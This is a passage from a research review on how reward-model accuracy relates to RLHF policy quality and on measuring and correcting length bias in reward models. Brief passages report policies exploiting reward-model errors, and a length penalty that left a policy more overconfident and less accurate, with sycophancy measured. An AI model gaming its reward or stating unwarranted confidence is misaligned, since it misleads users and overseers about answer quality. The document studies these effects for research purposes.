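| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| *None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before DPO)* | | | *1178* |
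| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Training with four of the nine reward models did not improve the original model. The lowest scores are within the margin of error of the original model's score, so the training may have had no effect rather than made the model worse.

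Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor. The team reports a correlation of 0.77 between its measures and the Arena scores. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by the kinds of prompt it handled worst. The team suggests that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Accuracy on checkable answers was less predictive, and mathematics was the most predictive subject. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome.

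The team also tested whether a reward model's scores ranked the 20 chatbots in the voting data correctly. Accuracy on this test had almost no relation to how well the trained policy performed. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chatbots almost perfectly on the harder prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy in the table, and the policy trained with it did no better than the original model. A ranking of chatbots averages over many responses, so individual errors cancel out, but DPO trains on the individual comparisons.

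With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures, which inflates the correlation of the best one. The setup also favoured the voting data, because most of the training prompts and all the final votes came from the same website as the test.

### Accuracy and policy quality in other experiments

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's test accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces the "proxy gap". The gap is smallest for best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests. The quality of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87 with the models' scores on RewardBench 2.

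The team got a different result when it used 17 reward models to train the same policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

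Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a similar difference in a synthetic setting. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the "true" reward for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

Correlations are often weaker when the reward models are more varied. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, treating a separate reward model as the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for measures designed to predict improvement better. Liu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench scores and policy performance, which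 they describe as strong, but they tested only four reward models.

Reward models with nearly identical test scores can also lead to opposite training outcomes. Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B as generative reward models, which write an assessment of two responses before naming the better one. Their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The team then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

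### Why equal accuracy can produce different policies

Accuracy depends on which response the reward model scores higher, not on the size of the gap. It is also measured only on responses in the test set, while training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which may be unlike those responses.

In this example, a prompt has four possible responses, ranked A, B, C, D from best to worst. The test set contains only A, B and C, and three reward models all rank these correctly, so each has 100% accuracy. The table shows the policy each would produce under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, calculated by multiplying each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

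| | Starting probability | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 | Score from model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.45% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 49.45% | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| C | 1% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D (not in the test set) | 0.1% | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| **Final probability of A** | | **88%** | **51%** | **51%** |
| **Final probability of D** | | **0%** | **0%** | **42%** |

Model 2 gives nearly the same score to the two responses that the policy usually gives, so training changes almost nothing. Model 3 makes one error, on a response that the policy gives once in a thousand attempts, and training makes that response common. In best-of-N sampling with a small N, model 2 would do as well as model 1 because only the ranking matters, and D would rarely appear among the candidates.

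Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of the problem with model 2. The problem arises when reward variance is low, meaning that the scores differ little across the responses the policy is likely to give. The training signal is then weak, and the true reward rises slowly however accurate the reward model is. Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can work well for training one policy and poorly for another.

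The team tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with an existing reward model as the true reward. They made a perfectly accurate reward model by keeping the true ranking but shrinking the gaps between rewards. A policy trained with it improved more slowly than policies trained with reward models that were right only about two-thirds of the time on the policy's own responses. Across the six reward models they compared, early improvement correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Including the compressed reward model makes accuracy look less useful than it normally is. Large gaps also don't help if they are wrong. In another of the team's experiments, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

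The experiment also showed that a reward model's score depends heavily on which responses it is tested on. A reward model trained only on existing preference data scored 76% on responses from that dataset and 59% on responses from the policy. One trained entirely on the policy's responses scored 63% and 66%. The first would score higher on a standard benchmark, but reward models of that kind worked poorly for training and tended to produce policies that exploited their errors. This dependence is also a reason to doubt that a fixed test set can show that a correction for length or any other bias works.

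Some reward errors help training. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with one excellent response worth 1, a more common mediocre response worth 0.8, and bad responses worth −1. When trained on these true values, the policy first settled on the mediocre response and stayed there for a long time. When the reward wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the policy moved directly to the excellent one. Errors about responses that score below the policy's current average are usually harmless, because training makes those responses less likely anyway. Pairwise accuracy counts all these errors equally.

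### Testing what a reward model has learned

Several tests try to identify which features of an answer a reward model rewards, rather than count how often it chooses correctly. Lai and colleagues checked the reasons that generative reward models write for their choices. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has a bulleted list. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that missed the real difference between the answers, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. This is consistent with the collapse of the policy trained with RRM-32B, but a comparison of two reward models isn't enough to establish the cause. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was only 6%, which may be because it also wrote the reference reasons and judged whether each model's reasons matched them.

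Standard reward models output scores without explanations. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method for finding a written rubric that reproduces a reward model's choices. One language model writes candidate rubrics, and an LLM judge applies each rubric to pairs of responses. The first model is trained with reinforcement learning, and its reward depends on how closely the judge's preference probabilities match the reward model's. The first model's prompt also includes feedback on its earlier attempts.

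The team applied this to two reward models, one trained on preferences from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on preferences from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the ordinary users' model ranked relevance and concrete results above accuracy, and described usable content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured a confident tone and accepting the user's premise. The rubric for the experts' model favoured direct answers, short refusals and honesty about what the model had done. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so their preferences are not the only source of the contrast. In a separate test on web pages, the reward model scored a page with a better layout higher even though its buttons were broken.

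For the ordinary users' model, the final rubrics reached about 76% accuracy, while rubrics trained directly on the human labels reached about 64%. The team attributes the difference to the reward model smoothing out noise in the labels. If accuracy here means agreement with the reward model, as it does elsewhere in the post, rubrics trained on that model's choices also had a built-in advantage. Even a rubric that matches the reward model's choices may describe features that only correlate with their real cause. The team has not yet shown that editing a rubric and training on the result changes a policy as intended.

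*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents MRMBench, a benchmark that tests how well properties of a response can be predicted from a reward model's internal state. Wang, Huo and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and trained a simple classifier on the state at the last token, which the reward model normally converts into its score. The six properties are harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The easy version has two labels per property and the hard version has three. The best reward model, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one.

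Some of these figures may reflect how common each label is more than they reflect the reward models. Five of the 16 reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version, as they would if their classifiers always gave the most common label.

To test whether the benchmark predicts policy quality, the team trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy with PPO. For every property, the correlation between the hard-version score and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. But the ten reward models were built from only two Llama models and otherwise differed in the amount of training data, which ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, so any measure that improves with more data would probably have correlated strongly with win rate.

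A probe can show that a reward model's internal state contains information about a property such as verbosity, but not that this information affects the score. The final layer might not use it, even if the probe's classifier detects it easily. To find out whether verbosity raises the score, researchers need to change the response and score it again, or score a large set of controlled responses, such as every token in the vocabulary as a complete answer.

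## How does response length enter a reward model's score?

Longer responses can win comparisons because they often contain more useful content, such as an extra step in a calculation or an exception to a rule. But a person, an LLM judge or a reward model may also reward length itself, in which case padding an answer raises its score.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of information. They used GPT-4 as the judge and compared its ordinary answers with altered versions. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the tripled version won fewer than half of its comparisons. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers written to cover a topic thoroughly won more than half, and deliberately brief ones won fewer. In these tests,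 GPT-4 rewarded the extra information that usually comes with length. However, the padding was crude and easy to spot, and an LLM judge can behave differently from a reward model trained on preference pairs.

### How training picks up length

Preference labels can't show whether longer responses won for their content or their length unless some pairs separate the two, for example by comparing a complete short answer with a padded long one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a larger dataset alone does not solve this, because many reward functions fit the same preferences.

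Real datasets contain some of these pairs, but the longer response usually still wins more often than not. The Bradley-Terry loss turns even a small imbalance into a reward for length. Take a reward model that ignores everything except length and gives the longer response in each pair b extra points. If the longer response is the chosen one in a share p of the pairs, the average loss is

loss(b) = −p log σ(b) − (1 − p) log σ(−b)

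At b = 0 the slope of this loss is ½ − p, so when p is above one half, training can lower the loss by raising b until it reaches log[p/(1 − p)]. If longer responses win 63% of the time (p = 0.63), the loss is lowest when the bonus b is about 0.53 points.

A real reward model also learns about quality. If the labels depended only on quality and the model measured it perfectly, length would add nothing to its predictions, so the best length bonus would be zero even with p at 63%. But length is easier to measure than quality, so it can stand in for whatever the model has failed to learn about quality. If labelers favour long answers, the bonus would remain even in a model that measured quality perfectly.

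### Length in early reward models

The best-known demonstration comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models based on Llama-7B on three datasets and used each one to train a policy with PPO:

- **WebGPT** has 19,600 pairs of long answers to general questions, labelled by people.
- **Stack** has technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes is the chosen one. The team used 100,000 pairs.
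- **RLCD** has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies. A language model wrote both replies, and its instructions for the rejected one asked for something worse, such as an unhelpful answer.

In all three cases, the policies' answers grew longer and their rewards rose. To measure how much of the gain came from length, the team sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards within each bin. If a policy moves from 100-token to 200-token answers, and answers of each length score the same as before, the gain within bins is zero and the whole improvement counts as an effect of length.

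| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain found within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
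| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The win rates are against the instruction-tuned model that PPO started from. The length-only runs replaced the reward model with a formula that gives 1 point to an answer of a target length and less to shorter or longer ones. This formula does not depend on the question, yet the win rates it produced were within two percentage points of those from the learned reward models.

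On WebGPT, the reward model was less than six points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer, but its scores correlated with length at 0.72. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs, an imbalance that seems too small to explain such a strong correlation. To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data and recorded the gap between the chosen and rejected scores for each pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most of the data. Where the gap was large, the model usually scored the longer response higher, including in most of the cases where it was confidently wrong. They conclude that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer response wins, may have dominated training. Balancing the lengths in the data removed the correlation for WebGPT and Stack but hardly changed it for RLCD,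 so imbalance is not the only cause.

Longer responses can also score lower. The team also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and its scores fell with length, with a correlation of about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are short and usually harmless.

### What the early experiment could not show

The win rates came from AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's language models. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these annotators may themselves favour length, in which case a policy trained to write longer answers would win without being better.

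The longest-of-eight comparison suggests that this explanation is incomplete. On WebGPT, the longest answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so training on length must have changed something else about the answers. The team suggests that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy reaches the target length by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%, even though the answers were longer.

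The analysis by length bins has a similar limit, since it counts any improvement that comes with a longer answer as an effect of length. One WebGPT question asks which mixture a strong magnet can separate. Before PPO, the policy chose paper and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and added a long explanation. The new answer is better, but it falls in a much higher length bin, so any gain in reward would be attributed to length. The 2% figure for WebGPT therefore doesn't mean that the other 98% of the gain came from padding. That figure also rests on few comparable answers, because the lengths before and after PPO barely overlapped. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share of the gain within bins was 15%.

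### Correlation and effect

The correlations in the table also mix the effect of length with the effects of other differences between long and short responses, such as spelling, formatting and effort. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of length by asking GPT-4o to make responses longer or shorter and change nothing else. GPT-4o also made other changes, such as fixing typos, so they had it rewrite each new version back towards the original length. They then compared the two rewritten versions, which should share most of these side effects.

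In one example, a reward model called ArmoRM gave a short, carelessly typed answer about the history of first-person shooter games a score of 0.117, and gave a longer rewrite 0.155. After GPT-4o shortened the rewrite, the score was still 0.147, so about four-fifths of the increase came from the rewrite's cleaner writing rather than its length.

Reber and colleagues checked the double-rewrite method on a classifier that detects positive sentiment in film reviews, which should not respond to length. As they strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the sample, a simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing apparent effect of length, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. On real reward models, simple comparisons also gave much larger length effects than the double-rewrite method. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an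 artifact of simple comparisons.

Other controlled tests still find some preference for length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same rewriting method to make wordier versions of answers to 100 questions. They then tested four reward models, trained on Skywork's preference data, and three LLM judges. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, including length, jargon and vagueness, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with the choices of people who judged the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues trace this to imbalances in the training data, which the reward models appear to exaggerate.

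Even these rewrites don't fully isolate length. In the paper's example, the wordier answer about exercise mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, none of which appear in the shorter one. It is hard to lengthen an answer without adding content, so part of the preference may be for the extra details.

### Newer models that penalise length

Mathematics problems avoid some of this difficulty because the answer is right or wrong whatever its length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the team picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The same Llama model then rewrote the correct solution to be two to three times as long, with the same answer. This gave three responses per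 problem:

- a concise correct solution, averaging 171 words
- a verbose correct solution, averaging 477 words
- an incorrect solution, averaging 184 words

Each reward model scored all three solutions. The team measured how often the concise correct solution outscored the incorrect one, and how often the verbose correct solution did. If length has no effect on this ranking, the two rates should be equal. The table also shows the rates after a correction described below.

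| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Concise, after correction | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

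DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not tell correct from incorrect solutions when they were about equally long. Its 83.7% on verbose solutions therefore reflects a preference for length, not mathematical ability. The four newer models are biased toward shorter solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked the correct solution higher 81% of the time when it was concise, but only 56% when it was verbose.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, where efforts to remove the preference for verbosity may have gone too far. The experiment did not vary the training data, so it can't confirm this explanation. Any mistakes or awkward wording that Llama introduced while expanding the solutions would also lower the scores of the verbose versions.

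### Finding and removing a length direction

The correction works on the reward model's internal state at the last token, which is a long list of numbers. The team averaged this state over verbose correct solutions, did the same for concise correct solutions to the same problems, and subtracted one average from the other. Rescaled to a unit vector, the difference gives a direction p along which verbose and concise solutions differ. The team then removed the part of each new state h that lies along p:

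h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the final layer is linear, with weights w, the score changes from w · h to

w · h − (p · h)(w · p)

The factor p · h measures how "verbose" the state is, and w · p measures how much the final layer rewards verbosity. The correction lowers the scores of verbose responses if w · p is positive and raises them if w · p is negative, so the same procedure can correct either a preference for length or a penalty on it.

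For example, suppose the state has two numbers, one for verbosity and one for correctness, and the final layer weights them −0.5 and 1. A verbose correct solution with the state (3, 2) scores −1.5 + 2 = 0.5. A concise incorrect one with the state (0.5, 1) scores higher, at −0.25 + 1 = 0.75. Removing the first number changes the scores to 2 and 1, so the correct solution then scores higher.

In the real models, the correction nearly closed DeBERTa's gap and reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 25 percentage points to about 6. The small change in Skywork-Llama-8B's gap was not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise solutions stayed almost the same in the four newer models. DeBERTa ended up near chance on both kinds of solution, because the correction removes a preference for length but does not improve a model's ability to judge mathematics.

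The direction p reflects every average difference between the two sets of solutions, including Llama's style when it expands a text. A single direction may also miss part of the signal. The team trained a classifier to recognise verbose solutions from the internal state and measured its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing one direction lowered the AUC from 0.996 to 0.509. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, which means that much of the information about length remained.

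The correction had modest effects outside the test for which it was designed. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The team does not consider this a meaningful loss, but its threshold was five percentage points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on that benchmark. In a separate best-of-64 test on GSM8K, with directions computed from other problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. For open-ended prompts, the team computed new directions from the longest and shortest responses. After a statistical adjustment for length, an LLM judge preferred the corrected selections for four of the five reward models, but for AllenAI-Llama-8B they won only 46% of the time.

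### What counts as length bias

AllenAI-Llama-8B penalises verbose solutions in the GSM8K test, but its scores on RewardBench 2 have a correlation of 0.37 with length. The correction increased that correlation to 0.44. The longer responses in RewardBench 2 may often be better, in which case a good reward model should score them higher on average, so the increase alone doesn't show that the correction made the model worse.

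Fein and colleagues therefore allow length to affect the score, as long as it does not make the reward model score an incorrect answer above a correct one. A model that gives a concise correct solution 3 points, a verbose correct one 2 and an incorrect one 1 meets this standard, although verbosity lowers the score. If the verbose correct solution scored 0.5, the model would fail.

This standard works only where correctness can be checked, and it does not determine how a reward model should rank two correct answers of different lengths. For open-ended questions, Bharadwaj and colleagues instead compare reward models with people. By their standard, a model should prefer the longer version of an answer about as often as people do, so a preference for length is acceptable where people share it.

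## Can the effect of length be removed?

Researchers have tried to remove the effect of length by changing the training pairs, the reward model, its scores, and the way the policy learns from those scores. Each approach has produced shorter answers. It is harder to show that the answers are better, or that training hasn't strengthened some other unwanted feature.

### Changing the training pairs

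The simplest correction is to keep as many pairs where the longer response wins as pairs where the shorter one wins. For a reward model whose only input is length, this makes the best length bonus zero.

When Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT in this way, the correlation between score and length fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell about nine points to 52.6%, below that of a rule that always picks the longer response. The policies gave mixed results, which Lamparth and colleagues collect in a survey of published corrections. The policy trained with balanced data won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary one on Stack and 44% on RLCD. In a later test on WebGPT by Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), the balanced policy's answers shrank from 198 tokens before training to 125, and it won 25% of its comparisons and lost 45%.

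Balancing can only select from existing pairs. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, created new ones:

1. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one.
2. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the responses in two ways. Content-fixed rewrites change the length but keep the meaning, for example by adding filler or deleting repetition. Length-fixed rewrites keep the length but change the content, for example by removing details or substituting other information.
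3. A 3-billion-parameter reference model scored the originals and the content-fixed rewrites. If more than half of the rewrites reversed its preference, the team classed the pair as length-biased. This happened in 47% of pairs.
4. For these pairs, the reversed preferences became training data. Suppose the model preferred a long response A to a short response B, but preferred B once A had been shortened to A′. The new pair has B as the chosen response and A′ as the rejected one.
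5. The team added length-fixed pairs, with the original as the chosen response and a version with worse content as the rejected one.

This produced 412,286 pairs, which the team used to fine-tune an existing reward model. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response, the model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, so the strong preference for length had gone, but random guessing would score 50%. The model's average on the original RewardBench was 50.6%, also near guessing, and its accuracy on the chat category had fallen from 71.8% to 49.1%. On RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, it reached 27.6%. These tests give little evidence that the corrected model can recognise a better answer, although a policy trained with it improved considerably, as described below.

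### Do rewrites change only the length?

The method assumes that a rewriter can change length without changing content, and that any preference between two responses of similar length reflects their content. Kim and colleagues checked the rewrites with a classifier they had trained themselves. It rejected about 1% of the length-fixed pairs and even fewer of the content-fixed ones. Such a low rejection rate could mean that the rewrites were good or that the classifier missed bad ones.

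Even a rewrite with the same meaning can differ in quality. Filler makes writing worse, so a reward model that lowers its score after filler is added may be judging correctly. Some of the rewrites also changed the formatting. Shortening an answer can remove phrases such as "I think" or "in most cases", which makes it sound more confident. Reber and colleagues found in double-rewrite experiments that such side effects can be larger than the effect of length. Almost any edit can also reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. The 47% figure therefore probably includes pairs in which length was not the cause.

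A reward model could also order the length-fixed pairs correctly by detecting GPT-4o-mini's style, because in all of them the chosen response is an original and the rejected one is a GPT-4o-mini rewrite. These pairs make up about half of the training set. Such a shortcut would fit the weak results on RewardBench, but the experiment doesn't test whether this happens. Rewriting both responses with the same model would remove this difference in style.

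*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses existing responses instead of rewriting them. It pairs each prompt with responses written for other prompts, and labels those responses as worse than one written for the prompt itself. Even a long response is labeled worse if it was written for another prompt, so length alone predicts the label poorly. However, a reward model mainly learns relevance from these pairs, not how to rank two relevant answers of different lengths. Single-token pairs avoid the length problem because both sides have the same number of tokens by construction.

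### Comparing one response under two prompts

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether reward models use the prompt. They trained six models on the OpenAssistant dataset, then replaced every prompt in the test set with "empty prompt". Accuracy hardly changed; one model scored 62.8% with the real prompts and 65.2% without them. The chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of test pairs, so a preference for length could explain most of this accuracy.

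Their correction keeps the response the same and changes the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue, the chosen response has 120 words and the rejected one has 80. The method creates a second prompt that adds "in 100 words or fewer" and trains the reward model on two comparisons:

- The 120-word response should score higher under the original prompt than under the new one, because it breaks the limit.
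- The 80-word response should score higher under the new prompt than under the original, because it meets the limit.

Writing x for the original prompt, x₁ for a prompt whose limit the chosen response breaks and x₂ for one whose limit the rejected response meets, the added loss is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x₁, chosen)) − w log σ(r(x₂, rejected) − r(x, rejected))

where w sets the balance between the two terms. The model also trains on the ordinary preference pairs.

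The same response appears on both sides of this loss, so any bonus that depends only on the response cancels. The new pairs therefore don't directly penalise length. Cai and colleagues argue that the pairs train the model to treat length as separate from quality. The loss alone doesn't guarantee this, so the evidence for the method has to come from its results.

Both kinds of comparison are necessary. A model trained with only the first kind could lower its score whenever a prompt contains a length limit, without checking the response, and a model trained with only the second could raise its score in the same way. In four models trained with just one kind, accuracy on a length-balanced test was between 50% and 59%. With both kinds, it was between 70% and 72%.

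The ordinary reward models scored 54% to 61% on this test. GPT-4o created the test by rewriting each original pair twice, making the better response shorter in one version and longer in the other. Like the method of Kim and colleagues, the test therefore depends on the rewrites preserving quality. But it contains no length limits, so the corrected models could not pass it just by repeating what they had learned from the new pairs.

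### Separate outputs for quality and length

ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs and adds them together during training. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. After training, developers discard the length output and use the other as the reward.

A reward can depend on length even when its correlation with length is zero. For example, a reward that peaks at 200 words and falls equally on either side can have no correlation with length over a range centered on 200 words, even though length determines it completely. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are independent. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the paper's published results do not isolate the correction's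 effect on a trained policy.

Later tests of ODIN gave mixed results. Cai and colleagues found that a policy trained with ODIN won 41.6% of comparisons with the model it started from, while a policy trained with an ordinary reward model won 38.3%. Bu and colleagues found no advantage: the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%. Kim and colleagues found that ODIN lowered the win rate from 19.0% to 12.2%. The policy had achieved 17.0% before reinforcement learning, so the training run may have failed.

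Independence from length may also be the wrong goal. A request for a detailed comparison needs a longer answer than a request for a date. Bu and colleagues found that both balancing and ODIN more than doubled the error rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer answer. Their method keeps the length output and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. The policy trained with this method won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%, and its answers were 13% shorter.

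### Subtracting length from the score

Developers can also correct the scores of a finished reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve f that predicts the score from length, then subtracts it:

corrected score = r(prompt, response) − f(length)

Subtracting a fitted curve of score against length needs no retraining, but it can go wrong if the curve is fitted across many prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 100 words, both scoring 1, and another has answers of 250 and 300 words, both scoring 3. Length has no effect within either prompt, but the best straight line across all four answers rises by about 0.94 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line reduces the overall correlation between length and score to exactly zero, but it also puts the shorter answer to each prompt 0.47 points ahead of the longer one, when the two had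 been tied.

Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of problem in real reward models. They applied the correction to five models and used each to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, the average size of the overall correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the correlation within prompts, which affects the choice between answers, rose from 0.103 to 0.116. In one model, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23.

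The effects on quality were mixed. An LLM judge, with an adjustment for length, preferred the corrected choices for two reward models and the uncorrected choices for two others, each time by less than two percentage points. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the answers chosen by AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The team used one standard setting for all five models, so tuning the correction might have improved the results. The linear correction by Fein and colleagues, which uses long and short answers to the same prompt, reduced the correlation within prompts for all five models on AlpacaEval.

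### A penalty during policy training

A more direct approach is to charge the policy for every token. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. They replaced the reward with

r(prompt, response) − λ × (number of tokens)/100

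With λ = 8, an answer that is 50 tokens longer than another loses 4 points. If their original scores differ by 1 point, the shorter answer therefore ends up with the higher score. GRPO also usually divides the rewards by their spread within the group. When the answers are similar in quality, this turns even small differences in length into a strong training signal.

The team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and scored its responses with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They tested λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. Each run had 600 steps, with four responses per prompt and at most 256 tokens per response.

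They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that require a written answer. On TriviaQA, the policies also had to output a probability that their answer was correct.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
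| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the responses, but at λ = 8 the policy answered fewer factual questions correctly and stated higher confidence. Training without a penalty had neither effect. MMLU accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success. Sycophancy (last row) showed no clear trend.

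Lamparth and colleagues call this outcome *reward bias substitution*, in which a correction reduces one unwanted feature and training then favours another. In their explanation, reward models already tend to score confident answers higher, and a length penalty discourages hedging further because hedging takes extra words.

The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, from 24 to 43, but lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and higher confidence for only 4. The penalty may have damaged the policy's ability to answer factual questions in some other way. The team did not measure whether confidence had a greater effect on the reward after the correction, or whether the policy refused more questions. The results also varied between seeds, and the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA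 accuracy at λ = 8 was 29% to 52%. The experiment covered only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Other experiments with length penalties have also had poor results. Miao and colleagues (2025) used a similar penalty with PPO on three language models, and found that the policies still got worse late in training and began to refuse too many requests. Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to DPO, which in theory is equivalent to subtracting a fixed amount per token from its implicit reward. In one summarization setting, the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. But Cai and colleagues found that the same method raised win rates for three of four models and made almost no difference to the fourth.

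### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

A reward-model benchmark scores a fixed set of responses, but a policy generates its own. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test set includes the true quality of every response.

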